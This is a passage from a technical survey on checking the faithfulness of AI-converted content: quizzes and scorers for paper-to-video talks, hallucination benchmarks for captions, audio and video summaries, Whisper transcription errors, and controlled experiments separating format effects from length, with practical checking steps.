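Zhu and colleagues use a quiz called PresentQuiz to check talks made from research papers. A language model writes four-option multiple-choice questions from the paper, and a model that can process video watches the talk and answers them. The score is the share of correct answers.

PaperTalker's videos scored higher than the authors' own recordings on a quiz, with 84 versus 74 percent on details and 95 versus 91 percent on general understanding. But when ten people ranked the videos, they preferred the human ones. Human speakers may skip details on purpose, and the quiz counts every skipped detail as a failure.

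Some answers probably don't come from the videos. The researchers also tested Wan2.2, a general video generator, whose clips lasted four seconds. The quiz-taking model still answered 55 percent of the understanding questions correctly, when guessing would give 25 percent. A four-second clip can't explain a research paper, so the model probably relied on general knowledge or on clues in the answer options. A checker can measure this by giving the model the same quiz with and without a video and comparing the scores.

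Like other checks that take all their questions from the source, the quiz also misses additions.

### Scoring how claims are explained

EffectivePresentationScorer goes further by checking whether a video explains the claims behind each answer. Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, use the question of why a language-processing method called DefSent generalises well. The answer takes three claims: the method trains on whole sentences, this groups similar meanings together better, and better grouping improves generalisation. A language model extracts such claims from the paper and works out which depend on others. Models then score the video on each question:

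Presence = Σ d(c) × p(c) ÷ Z

Faithfulness = Σ d(c) × p(c) × f(c) ÷ Z′

Order = 1 − (pairs of claims in the wrong order ÷ n²)

Delivery = Σ i(c) × p(c) × t(c) × q(c) × a(c)

Each sum runs over the n claims needed for the answer. For a claim c, p is 1 if the video states it and 0 if not, and f is 1 if the statement agrees with the paper. The weight d reflects how deep the claim lies in the chain of dependencies, and i is its importance. The other terms are the share of narration time it gets (t), how fully the video explains it (q), and how well the picture matches the narration (a). Z and Z′ normalise the sums. The total for a question is:

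Utility = λ₁ × presence + λ₂ × faithfulness + λ₃ × order + λ₄ × delivery + λ₅ × engagement

Engagement covers pacing, variation in the voice and slide changes. Presence and faithfulness have the largest weights and engagement the smallest. A video's final score is the average over all questions. In the DefSent example, a lively video that never states the third claim gets the lowest score of three.

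The order score is lenient. If a video presents three claims in reverse order, all three pairs are out of order, and the score is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. The score can't fall below 0.5, however many claims there are.

To test the method, Mondal and colleagues collected 140 videos about 20 papers. Each paper had one talk by a person and six generated versions, most with deliberate faults such as missing background, a confusing order or poor pacing. Three people who had passed a test of background knowledge watched each video and answered questions about the paper. The human score for a video rises with correct answers and falls if viewers found it difficult or tiring. The table compares each method's ranking of the videos with the viewers' ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

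| Method | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| EffectivePresentationScorer | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| PresentQuiz | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o answers from transcript and still frames | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o answers from transcript only | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| VideoScore, a general video-quality metric | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The new method is clearly better on questions that require reasoning. Adding still frames to the transcript made little difference to GPT-4o's results, which suggests that this kind of quiz mostly tests the narration. A good quiz result therefore doesn't show that the pictures are right.

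When viewers' comments mentioned unfaithful content, EffectivePresentationScorer's feedback also mentioned it in only 60 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for missing background. The scorer can also miss invented statements, because all the claims it checks come from the paper. The human scores measure learning too, and a viewer can learn the right answers from a video that also contains false statements. The method is therefore useful for training videos and lectures, but the narration has to be checked claim by claim first.

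### Pointing at the right part of a diagram

A video's narration can be correct while the video highlights the wrong box in a diagram. *Helping Figures Tell their Story!* (Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber, 2026) presents a test for videos that walk through a diagram from a research paper. It has 114 examples, 49 of which record the parts a human speaker pointed at during each step.

Three scores cover the main ways the video can fail. Component faithfulness measures whether the highlighted parts and the explanation are correct, and concept coverage measures whether the video both highlights and explains the important parts. The third score counts excess highlighting, because a system could otherwise score well on coverage by highlighting the whole diagram.

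The team also tests narration and pointing separately. In the pointing test, every system gets the same human narration and chooses only what to highlight, so differences in narration can't cause a wrong highlight. The narration test separates claims that the paper should support from background information, which it checks against outside references. If a conversion isn't allowed to add anything, the background claims would have to be labeled or removed. The pointing test leaves out charts and plots of results, so it doesn't show whether a system points at the right bar.

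### When earlier frames bring back the past

In fully generated footage, a person's face or clothes may change between shots. To prevent this, many generators retrieve earlier frames and use them as a guide. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *More Memory, Better Videos?*, tested what this does when the story changes. They wrote 30 stories with 2,824 five-second segments and used the same generator to compare four retrieval methods with a version that had no access to earlier frames. A vision-language model judged which characters and objects appeared.

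| Measure | No earlier frames | With retrieved frames |
|---|---|---|
| Required characters and objects that appeared (percent) | 55.9 | 62.8–69.3 |
| Characters and objects shown that belonged in the scene (percent) | 97.7 | 91.5–93.8 |
| Forbidden characters and objects that stayed out (percent) | 96.8 | 84.5–89.8 |
| Similarity to the previous appearance (1 = identical) | 0.35 | 0.49–0.57 |

Retrieval made the videos more consistent, but it also brought back people and things that were no longer in the story. In one example from an earlier run, the character Uncle Chaiyao has died and the text mentions only his jacket, yet he reappears in the picture. In another, a short cape replaces a woman's scarf in the story, but the video still shows the scarf. This second mistake would raise the score on a consistency check, because the woman looks the same as before.

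In one part of the study, describing a character in the prompt helped more than retrieval. When characters returned after a long absence, the version without earlier frames showed 98 percent of them correctly if the prompt described how they now looked. Without the descriptions, it showed only 57 percent correctly, and one of the retrieval methods raised that only to 58 percent. Prompts for such a video should therefore describe each person's current appearance in every shot and say who must be absent.

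A second judging model found the same trade-off between required and forbidden items for all four methods, so the direction of the effect seems solid. The exact rates are less certain, because the second judge found only 36 percent of the required items without retrieval, compared with the first judge's 56 percent, and Chen and colleagues ran each story only once per method. They also wrote the stories to be full of such changes, so an ordinary explainer will have fewer of these errors. But a video about a fire could still show the building intact in a scene set a week later. The checker needs to know what is true at each point in the story, because the intact building would pass a check against a single list for the whole video.

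### Checking three tracks together

A video has three tracks to check: the narration, the on-screen text and the pictures. Suppose the building manager uploads the lift email with real photographs of the building, and a tool produces this 60-second video.

| Seconds | Narration | On-screen text | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | "The lift in Building B will be closed from Monday 9 March to Thursday 12 March." | "Building B lift closed 9–12 March" | Closed lift doors |
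| 15–25 | "Firefighters can still use it during the closure." | None | The same doors |
| 25–35 | "The closure affects about 40 people on floors 4 to 6." | "About 40 people affected, floors 4–6" | A stairwell |
| 35–40 | "Please send deliveries to Dock 2 ..." | "Deliveries" | The reception desk, without parcels |
| 40–45 | "... not to reception." | "Deliveries" | The loading bay at Dock 2 |
| 45–60 | "The contractor expects to reopen the lift on Friday 13 March but can't promise it." | "Friday 13 March" | People walking into the lift |

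The narration covers all eight claims listed from the email. The on-screen text covers four: the closure, its two dates and the people affected. The photographs can't establish any of the claims by themselves, since a picture of closed doors doesn't show which building they are in or when they will open. But none of the three tracks contains anything false. If the narration has to cover the email and the other two only have to avoid errors, each track passes.

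The narration is correct and both photographs are genuine, but the photographs appear in the wrong order. A courier who has never been to the building sees the reception desk while hearing "Dock 2" and the loading bay while hearing "not to reception", and may well take the parcels to the desk.

People who watch with the sound off encounter different errors. They see "Deliveries" over the reception desk and "Friday 13 March" over a working lift, which looks like a promise that the lift will be working that day.

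| What the viewer gets | Claims covered | False impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Narration only | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| On-screen text only | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| Photographs only | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Text and photographs, without sound | 4 of 8 | 2: deliveries go to reception; the lift will reopen on Friday |
| All three tracks | 8 of 8 | 2: the desk is Dock 2; the loading bay is reception |

To fix the video, the manager can remove the photograph of reception and show the loading bay throughout the sentence about deliveries. The captions can read "Deliveries: Dock 2" and "May reopen Friday 13 March, not certain", and a new one can state that firefighters may use the lift. The silent version then covers seven of the eight claims, including all the vital ones. The missing claim, the instruction not to use reception, is rated as useful.

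To find such errors, the checker first transcribes the finished soundtrack, since the narration may differ from the script, and compares the transcript with the claim list. The checker then takes a still from every shot and checks its text and picture separately. Next, the checker goes through the video shot by shot and writes down what a viewer would conclude from the sentence, caption and picture together. A script that lists the time of each shot makes this faster. Each conclusion needs support in the source, just like a written claim. Watching the video once without sound and listening to it once without looking shows what people will miss if they only watch or only listen.

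## Checking text made from images, recordings and video

A checker can split a caption, transcript or video summary into atomic claims like any other text. Finding support for each claim is harder, because the checker can't search a photograph or recording for a matching sentence. A person or a model has to look or listen, and a model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the text.

### What models get wrong in descriptions

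*ReLoop* (Yang, Li and Huang, 2025) illustrates the main kinds of error with a picture of a dog holding an orange frisbee. A model describing the picture may mention a cat that isn't there, call the frisbee green, say it is under the dog's paw, or say the dog is asleep.

The objects a model invents when describing a picture are often ones that usually appear with the objects shown. Given a picture of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, a model may add a mouse, because descriptions of desks in its training data often include one. Readers who can't see the picture have no reason to doubt such additions.

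In video, the pictures can lead a model to invent sounds. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video of a man in front of a boat, where the model reported the man's voice and the occasional splash of a jumping fish, but the soundtrack had neither. A sound can also lead a model to describe something that isn't on screen, though most of the examples in *MAD* are of invented sounds.

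Chung and colleagues reduce these errors by comparing the model's predictions with and without each modality. If "splash" is just as likely when the soundtrack is missing, the word doesn't come from the soundtrack, and the method lowers its probability. They also have the model classify each question as being about sound, pictures or both, and adjust the correction to match. The method improved Qwen2.5-Omni's results by 8.7 percent on CMM and 4.7 percent on AVHBench, two tests of such errors.

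### From object lists to separate error counts

The early tests looked only at objects. CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with a list that people made for the image:

CHAIRᵢ = named objects that are absent from the image ÷ all named objects

CHAIRₛ = captions that name at least one absent object ÷ all captions

*Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026) reports rates of 16.8 percent by the first formula and 51.3 percent by the second for LLaVA-1.5, an old vision-language model. The choice of unit changes the rate severalfold, as it does with clinic notes.

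POPE (2023) tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a mouse in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes three ways of choosing the absent objects: at random, from objects that are common overall, or from objects that usually occur with those in the picture. Questions about the last group test for errors like the computer mouse. But a model that answers every question correctly may still mention an absent mouse when it writes a caption.

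Neither test covers omissions. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) points out that a model can improve its CHAIR score by describing less. In the comparisons in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), most methods for reducing hallucination also made models mention fewer of the objects present.

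Researchers still report CHAIR and POPE, and according to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure of faithfulness has become standard. Newer tests cover more kinds of detail, such as CAPability, which scores captions on nine, and *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives results for two fairly recent models. The scores, out of 100, combine precision (the equivalent of support rate) and recall (the equivalent of coverage).

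| Detail | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Kind of object | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| Colour | 72.8 | 74.4 |
| Spatial relation | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| Number of objects | 48.5 | 43.5 |

Counts and positions therefore need the most checking. But some scores based on CAPability don't account for invented details. The judge described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) checks only whether a caption mentions a target such as a stain, so a long caption scores well no matter how much of it is invented.

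Comparing a model's caption with one written by a person has another problem. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) acknowledges that a detail found only in the model's caption may be invented, or it may be real and the person left it out. *ClaimDiff-RL* addresses this by having a model judge list the differences between the two captions, then check each contradiction or extra detail against the image. It counts hallucinations and missing facts separately.

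The human caption also helps the judge find errors. The judge found an average of 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had the human caption, compared with 0.97 and 0.44 in the same captions when it had only the image. A checker who uses a model judge should therefore give it a list of what the image contains as well as the image. Three experts agreed with about 87 percent of the judge's labels. Hallucination counts from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.54, but their counts of missing facts correlated at only 0.33, probably because it is harder to agree on what a caption should have included.

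### Sounds, shots and people in video

*OmniCapBench* (October 2026) applies separate counts to video. Each of its 786 videos comes with three lists: the people, objects and places; the sounds and their times; and the shots. A model has to produce the same lists. Simple rules check times and links between the lists, and a model judge compares the descriptions of matching items.

Separate scores for precision and recall make it easier to spot models that seem accurate because they mention little. MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small open model, had the highest precision of nine models on descriptions of places (76.3 out of 100), but its recall was 20.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as precise, at 75.6, and its recall was 51.8.

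Connecting details across a video was harder than naming them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.3 for finding sounds at the right time, 51.5 for attaching them to the right shot, and only 34.4 for tracking the same person or object from one shot to the next. A summary may therefore describe two people correctly but attribute to one what the other did. The models had to write their answers in a strict format, so some of these errors might not occur in ordinary prose.

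*OmniCapBench* also tested how much scores depend on the judge when each caption gets a single overall score. The same captions averaged 71 with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and 94 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the three judges compared only matched items, their averages were all between 57 and 58.

### Measuring what a video summary loses

These benchmarks need detailed annotations, which most videos don't have. *ViSIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no such annotations to estimate how much a summary leaves out, even if the summary combines text and still images. The method has four steps.

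1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a long, detailed caption of the full video.
2. GPT-5 picks up to 20 specific words from the caption, and the software hides them.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicts the hidden words from the video, then again from the summary alone.
4. The software multiplies the probabilities of the correct words in each case and compares the two results.

ViSIL = log [P(C | V) ÷ P(C | S)]

Here C is the caption, V the video and S the summary. The score is 0 if the summary is as useful as the video for predicting the words, and it rises as the summary loses more.

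Suppose the hidden words are "contractor" and "ladder", and the summary mentions the contractor but not the ladder. The two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 given the video, and 0.9 and 0.2 given the summary. The products are 0.72 and 0.18, so their ratio is 4 and the score is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

Li and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts what people learn, and found a modest relationship. Each extra point of ViSIL was associated with about 11 percent lower odds that a viewer would answer a question about the video correctly.

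The score measures only omission, so a summary that covers the whole video and adds a false sentence could still score well. Li and colleagues argue that an invented detail lowers the score because it doesn't help to predict the hidden words, but this means only that the invention earns no credit. The method also can't count anything that Gemini 2.5 Pro left out of the caption in the first step. Li and colleagues did not test summaries with sound.

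### Short summaries and the errors people miss

The *ViSIL* study also compared full videos with short summaries by having 37 people answer questions after seeing each video in one format. They got 80.36 percent right after watching the full video and 78.57 percent after seeing a summary with text and three still images. They took about 85 seconds with the video and 66 with the summary.

With so few people, one or two answers could explain the difference in accuracy. The questions came from a collection that tests the order of scenes, which three images and a short text can convey well. The result therefore doesn't show that a summary can replace a video when someone needs an exact figure or a speaker's tone. Viewers also rated their confidence lower after the summary (3.43 out of 5) than after the video (4.04).

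In a separate test, 29 people watched a video and then judged whether a summary matched it. Some of the summaries had altered text or images.

| Change to the summary | Fall in accuracy with one image (percentage points) | Fall in accuracy with three images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 8.62 | 43.10 |
| Altered images | 13.79 | 12.07 |

These figures show how much accuracy fell compared with unaltered summaries, not the share of errors that people missed. People were much worse at noticing false text when it came with three genuine images, even though they had just seen the video. Li and colleagues think the extra images masked the errors. The test used only six videos, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

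Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite weakness. Its accuracy dropped to 50 percent when the images were wrong but hardly changed when the text was altered. This suggests having a model check the text of an illustrated summary and a person check the images, though a newer model may be better at both.

### Training a captioner to lose less

Measures of loss can also help train models. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Jia and colleagues found that captions often lost the animal's breed. Their training method, Cross-modal Identity Mapping, uses each caption as a search query. If the caption is specific, the images the search returns should resemble one another. If the caption is also correct, they should resemble the original image.

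The search compares the new caption with the captions of images in a large collection and takes the five closest matches. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers of length 1, and the method calculates two scores:

Consistency = length of the average of the five lists

Relevance = s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/4 + s₄/8 + s₅/16

Each s is the similarity between the original image and one of the five results, starting with the closest match. Searching with "An animal indoors" returns a mixture of pictures, so the caption's consistency is low. If the cat is really a Persian, "A Siamese cat on a sofa" still has high consistency because the search returns similar pictures, but its relevance is lower. The reward is the sum of the two scores. For each training image, the model writes five captions, and training makes captions like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

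Jia and colleagues report these results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 images, mostly of people:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about relations | 23.76 | 44.15 |
| Object recall | 55.72 | 75.91 |
| Object precision | 82.35 | 80.31 |

The trained model described far more of each image but was slightly less precise. On a second set of images, object precision fell further, from 84.64 to 79.28, and most of the other models also lost some precision. Some of the extra objects may actually be in the image but missing from the human captions. Even so, someone who uses a model trained to omit less should expect to check more claims, and possibly more false ones.

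### Do cited videos support the claims?

Some search tools answer questions with claims taken from videos and cite those videos. A reader can check a cited web page in seconds but may have to watch an hour of video to check a single figure. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) tested how often the cited video supports the claim.

The study gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 questions and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. This produced 11,943 claim-video pairs: 7,084 on medicine, 779 on economics and 4,080 on general knowledge. Three AI models then judged each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The ranges in the table cover the three subjects.

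| Judge | Unsupported claims (percent) | Share of these that overstated the video (percent) | Share with details that the judge couldn't find (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0 | 6.2–8.8 | 58.1–82.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5 | 11.1–17.5 | 67.5–81.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7 | 60.3–66.2 | 24.2–30.3 |

The overall range is therefore 3.7 to 18.7 percent, mostly because judges differ in how strictly they treat overstatement. Few of the unsupported claims contradicted the video. More often, Gemini 2.5 Pro had added an exact date or a name, or made a statement sound more certain or more general than it was in the video. An added date or name can make a claim seem better researched.

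The three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7 percent of the pairs. Two people labelled about 200 claims, and the judges agreed with them on 80 to 95 percent. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one of the annotators accepted, so it may flag too many for a reader who tolerates some exaggeration. Its strictness makes it the safer judge for medical summaries.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also used logistic regression to find out which claims tended to fail:

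ln [p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a claim is unsupported, and each x is a property of the claim or video. One property is the share of the claim's noun phrases that appear in the video's text. Its coefficient was between −1.6 and −3.1 in all nine combinations of judge and subject. All else being equal, the odds of being unsupported are therefore about 5 to 21 times lower for a claim whose noun phrases all appear in the video's text than for a claim with none that do. Claims closer in meaning to the transcript were also unsupported less often, and longer claims were unsupported more often.

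Part of this correlation may come from the judges, who could find support more easily when the words match. It is still useful, because a program can list the names, numbers and noun phrases in a summary that don't appear in the transcript, and a person can check those first.

### What a transcript can't confirm

The main audit did not use the pictures, so a number that appeared only in an on-screen chart counted as unsupported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello later gave Gemini 3 Flash the video itself for 1,028 pairs, half of which had been judged unsupported. It could process 997 of them and judged 62.6 percent supported, up from 50 percent. The net change was about 125 claims, or roughly a quarter of those previously judged unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims in the main audit were therefore probably supported on screen, but the sample was not random, so it can't give a corrected overall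 rate.

The audit could also miss errors in other ways. A transcript doesn't show that a speaker was joking or pointing at something that contradicted the words. The audit didn't measure coverage, so a claim could pass even if the answer left out the video's main warning. The transcripts came from Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI that sometimes writes words that nobody spoke.

### Words written over silence

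Whisper has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder is a language model, so when the sound carries little information, it may write whatever text is likely to come next. The training data probably made this worse. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), nobody checked the data by hand, and it may have paired silence, noise or music with unrelated text.

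*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 recordings through Whisper. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented text was more common for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia.

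Zolkepli measured the problem using recordings that should produce empty transcripts. The table compares Whisper large-v3 with a version that other developers trained on Malay speech and on audio without speech.

| Test | Whisper large-v3 (percent) | Malay version (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for room noise (42 clips) | 61.9 | 16.7 |
| Wrote words for music (600 clips) | 97.0 | 31.0 |
| Wrote words for other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9 | 9.3 |
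| Recovered phrases that someone did say | 69.8 | 41.1 |

These rates apply to clips with no speech, so they show what can happen in a long pause or while music plays. They don't mean that most transcripts of meetings contain invented sentences. Training the Malay version (last row) to stay silent made it invent much less but miss more real speech, and it deleted all the speech in 58 percent of the clips with repeated words.

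Zolkepli reduced both errors by including in the training data audio without speech and synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8 percent of real recordings without voices.

Whisper also has a built-in filter that discards a passage if the model estimates a probability above 0.6 that it contains no speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, left this filter on, and large-v3 still wrote text for 44.25 percent of 800 clips of everyday sounds. Their correction to the decoder's internal calculations reduced this to 8.38 percent, but it also discarded between 0.41 and 9.97 percent of real speech recordings,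 depending on the version of Whisper and the test. They suggest flagging doubtful passages for review instead of deleting them, which is better for any transcript that matters.

Other recognisers have the same problem. In a test with recordings of noise, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 percent of the files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3 percent. The paper's own system did so for 4.5 percent.

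A standard accuracy test can miss these errors. Zolkepli searched collections of recordings for clips that made Whisper fail and found that 54.7 percent of the clips from AudioSet, which contains unedited YouTube sound, did so. The rate was 0.41 percent for GigaSpeech, which also includes YouTube audio but keeps only the parts with speech. Anyone choosing a recogniser should therefore test it on complete recordings, including the pauses and background noise.

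### Checking a caption, a transcript and a video summary

To check a caption:

1. Look at the image before reading the caption and list what the reader needs to know, including any important counts, positions and text.
2. Find each claim in the image. Point to every object the caption names, especially ones that usually belong in such a scene.
3. Count the objects and check left and right again, since models often get these wrong.
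4. Compare quoted text character by character, and remove names, causes and feelings that the image doesn't establish.
5. Compare the caption with the list from the first step to find omissions.

A transcript needs a check for both invented and missing speech:

1. Run a voice activity detector, a separate program that marks where people are speaking. Listen to every passage where the transcript has words but the detector found no speech, and every passage where the reverse is true.
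2. Search for repeated phrases and stock endings such as "thank you for watching". Listen before deleting them, because someone may have said them.
3. Listen to every name, number and negation in a vital claim.
4. Mark unclear words as inaudible. Medical scribes work from the same kind of recording, and a guess about an unclear answer can end up in a patient's record.

For a video summary, the checker should correct the transcript first, because both the summary and any model judge may depend on it. The checker should then decide whether each claim is about speech, other sounds or pictures. They can listen for the sounds without watching and look for the visual details with the sound off, so that what they see doesn't influence what they think they hear, or the reverse. They should prioritize names, figures and phrases that don't appear in the transcript, but look for them on screen before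 rejecting them.

For claims about what a person did, the checker should confirm that each shot shows the same person. For opinions and cautious statements, the checker should play the passage and compare how certain the speaker sounds with how certain the summary's wording is. If the summary includes still images, it's best to read its text once with the images hidden. To find what the summary left out, the checker should list the video's main points before reading the summary, then compare the two as a last step.

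## Finding out whether the change of format caused the error

Suppose a model turns the lift email into a 15-second video, and the narrator promises that the lift will reopen on Friday. Comparing the video with the claim list shows the error but not its cause. A two-line text message written by the same model might have contained the same promise. If the video format caused the error, the building manager should choose another format or check videos more closely. If the short length caused it, text messages need the same check, and a longer video might be fine.

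To find out whether the same error would have occurred without the change of format, the manager has to rule out at least five other causes.

| Rival cause | How it could turn "expects" into "will" | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | The hedge doesn't fit | Set the same word limit for both formats |
| Weak source | The email is a blurred scan | Start from clean text |
| Model prior | Most notices give a firm date, so the model writes the usual wording | Use the same model for both formats |
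| Speed settings | The service generates one output in a faster, less exact way | Use the same settings |
| Faulty judge | The checker misses the error in one format | Plant known errors in both formats and count how many the checker finds |

Shorter outputs leave more out, while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) found that longer image descriptions generally contain more hallucinations. Some researchers therefore correct for length. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) also reports hallucinations per 100 tokens, and its method for reducing them has a modest advantage after this correction.

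Judges are also better at checking some formats than others. *OmniHallu* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on conversions between text and images, video or audio. They worked best on images and worst on audio, partly because the specialist models that check audio are weaker. A podcast and a picture could therefore have different measured error rates even if their real rates were the same.

### Changing only the format

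A controlled comparison keeps the sources, claim lists, model, settings and checker the same, and produces outputs in two formats, each at two lengths. In this invented example, a model makes 100 outputs for each combination of format and length, and the table shows how many turn an expectation into a promise.

| Length | Text (same format as the source) | Narrated video (new format) |
|---|---|---|
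| 120 words | 4 | 10 |
| 25 words | 30 | 38 |

The short video has 34 more errors than the long text. Shortening the text accounts for 26 of them, and changing the short text into a video adds only 8. Someone who compared only the long text with the short video might blame the format for all 34.

Even those 8 could be due to chance. With error rates of 30 and 38 percent, a study needs about 550 outputs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The outputs should also come from many sources, because you can learn little about other emails from 550 versions of one.

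Holding the length constant can hide part of the format's effect. If a model tends to write less when it makes a video, the errors caused by the shorter script are also caused by the format, so the comparison is worth running again with no word limit.

To check a single suspicious error, the manager can ask the same model for a 25-word text message ten times. If most of the messages also promise a Friday reopening, the video format isn't needed to explain the error.

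### The same words as text and as pictures

The closest published experiments change the format of the source instead of the output. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the words in 1,516 multiple-choice questions with pictures, such as a picture of playing cards for "cards". Accuracy fell for all 42 models tested, by between 4.2 and 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average.

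Pictures take up more of a model's input than words do, so the team also tested whether the extra input alone lowered accuracy. They restored the original words and added blank white pictures of the same size, and accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text-only result. They then replaced each word with a picture of the written word, and accuracy fell much less than it had with pictures of objects. Most of the loss therefore came from difficulty recognising the objects in the pictures.

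Some of the gap may arise because a picture of a thing is less exact than its name. Two people who tried to identify the intended words from a sample of the pictures got 92 and 89 percent right. The size of the gap also depends on how the team selected the questions. Gemini 3 Flash lost 4.2 points on questions that an older Gemini model had helped to select, and 7.7 points on questions that GPT-5-mini had helped to select.

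Models can lose a lot of accuracy even when the only change is from text to an image of that text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems in both forms. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6 percent with text to 30.7 percent with images. The model got 94.8 percent right when it first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its transcript, so misreading doesn't explain the drop. Models gave answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the problem was an image, and often skipped the working. Training models to apply their reasoning from the text versions to the images closed the gap.

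In these tests, the new format caused errors largely by making the model reason less. Someone who converts a scanned report can avoid some of these errors by having the model transcribe the scan first, checking the transcript, and then converting that. Transcribing first doesn't suit every document, though. In the same study, it ruined many models' results on programming tasks, probably because the transcripts lost the indentation.

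The image's appearance also affects accuracy. Changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting lowered it the most. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images of the real pages than with plain text, and GPT-5.2 rose from 52 to 77 percent. The effect also varies by model. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), showing text as an image lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.7.

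### When the source contradicts the model

Those experiments measure whether answers are correct. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because it tests whether a model follows a source that contradicts what the model learned in training. A document that gives the wrong founding year for Google poses the same problem.

The team first asked each of 13 models a question five times without a source, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text, and asked three more times. A model counted as following the passage only if all three answers matched it. The main score compares the two rates:

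Gap = (rate with image − rate with text) ÷ (rate with image + rate with text) × 100

A positive gap means that the model followed the passage more often as an image than as text. On the first of two question sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 42.9, which corresponds to a difference of 32 percentage points. An older model, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, followed the passage 15.5 points less often as an image, and seven of the 13 models differed by less than 4 points. GPT-4o followed the passage more often as an image on the first set and as text on the second. Changing the format can therefore make a model more or less faithful to its source.

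To check whether the models had simply misread the images, Lee and colleagues had three of the smaller models transcribe them. The transcripts matched the originals almost perfectly, scoring between 98.4 and 99.97 out of 100. LLaVA scored 99.2 on the second set, yet it followed those passages 29 points less often as images than as text. The team concludes that the problem lies in how models use what they read.

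The transcription test isn't strict enough to establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. In the second set, nearly every passage differs from a true one only in the answer, such as a single name. A model could silently restore the original name, as vision-language models correct misspelled words, and still get about 99 percent of a 100-word passage right. A better test would check only the changed name. LLaVA's transcription score of 99.8 on the first set is harder to explain this way, because those passages were completely different texts. The transcription test did not include Claude, which had the largest gap.

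The way software prepares an image can also reverse the result. When the team cut up images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, Qwen's gap on the second set went from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Preparing LLaVA's images Qwen's way changed little. Two finished products may therefore handle the same scan differently because of settings that are unrelated to its content and that users usually can't see.

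### Drawing what it can't describe

*Modal Aphasia*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, followed its film-poster test with a controlled test for the same gap between drawing and describing. The researchers trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew details such as eye colour and hairstyle about three times as accurately as they identified them in multiple-choice questions, where they did barely better than guessing.

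In a second experiment in *Modal Aphasia*, the models learned made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. One of them, Janus-Pro, put the shape in the right place in about 97 percent of its pictures. When asked what the position words meant, it scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The training went only from words to pictures, so the models had no practice describing what they learned. That may explain the result better than a general barrier between formats. Like ChatGPT-5 with the posters, the models worked from memory, so their mistakes are not conversion errors. Someone who needs a description of a well-known logo or poster is better off attaching the picture than relying on the model's memory.

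### When only the general idea gets through

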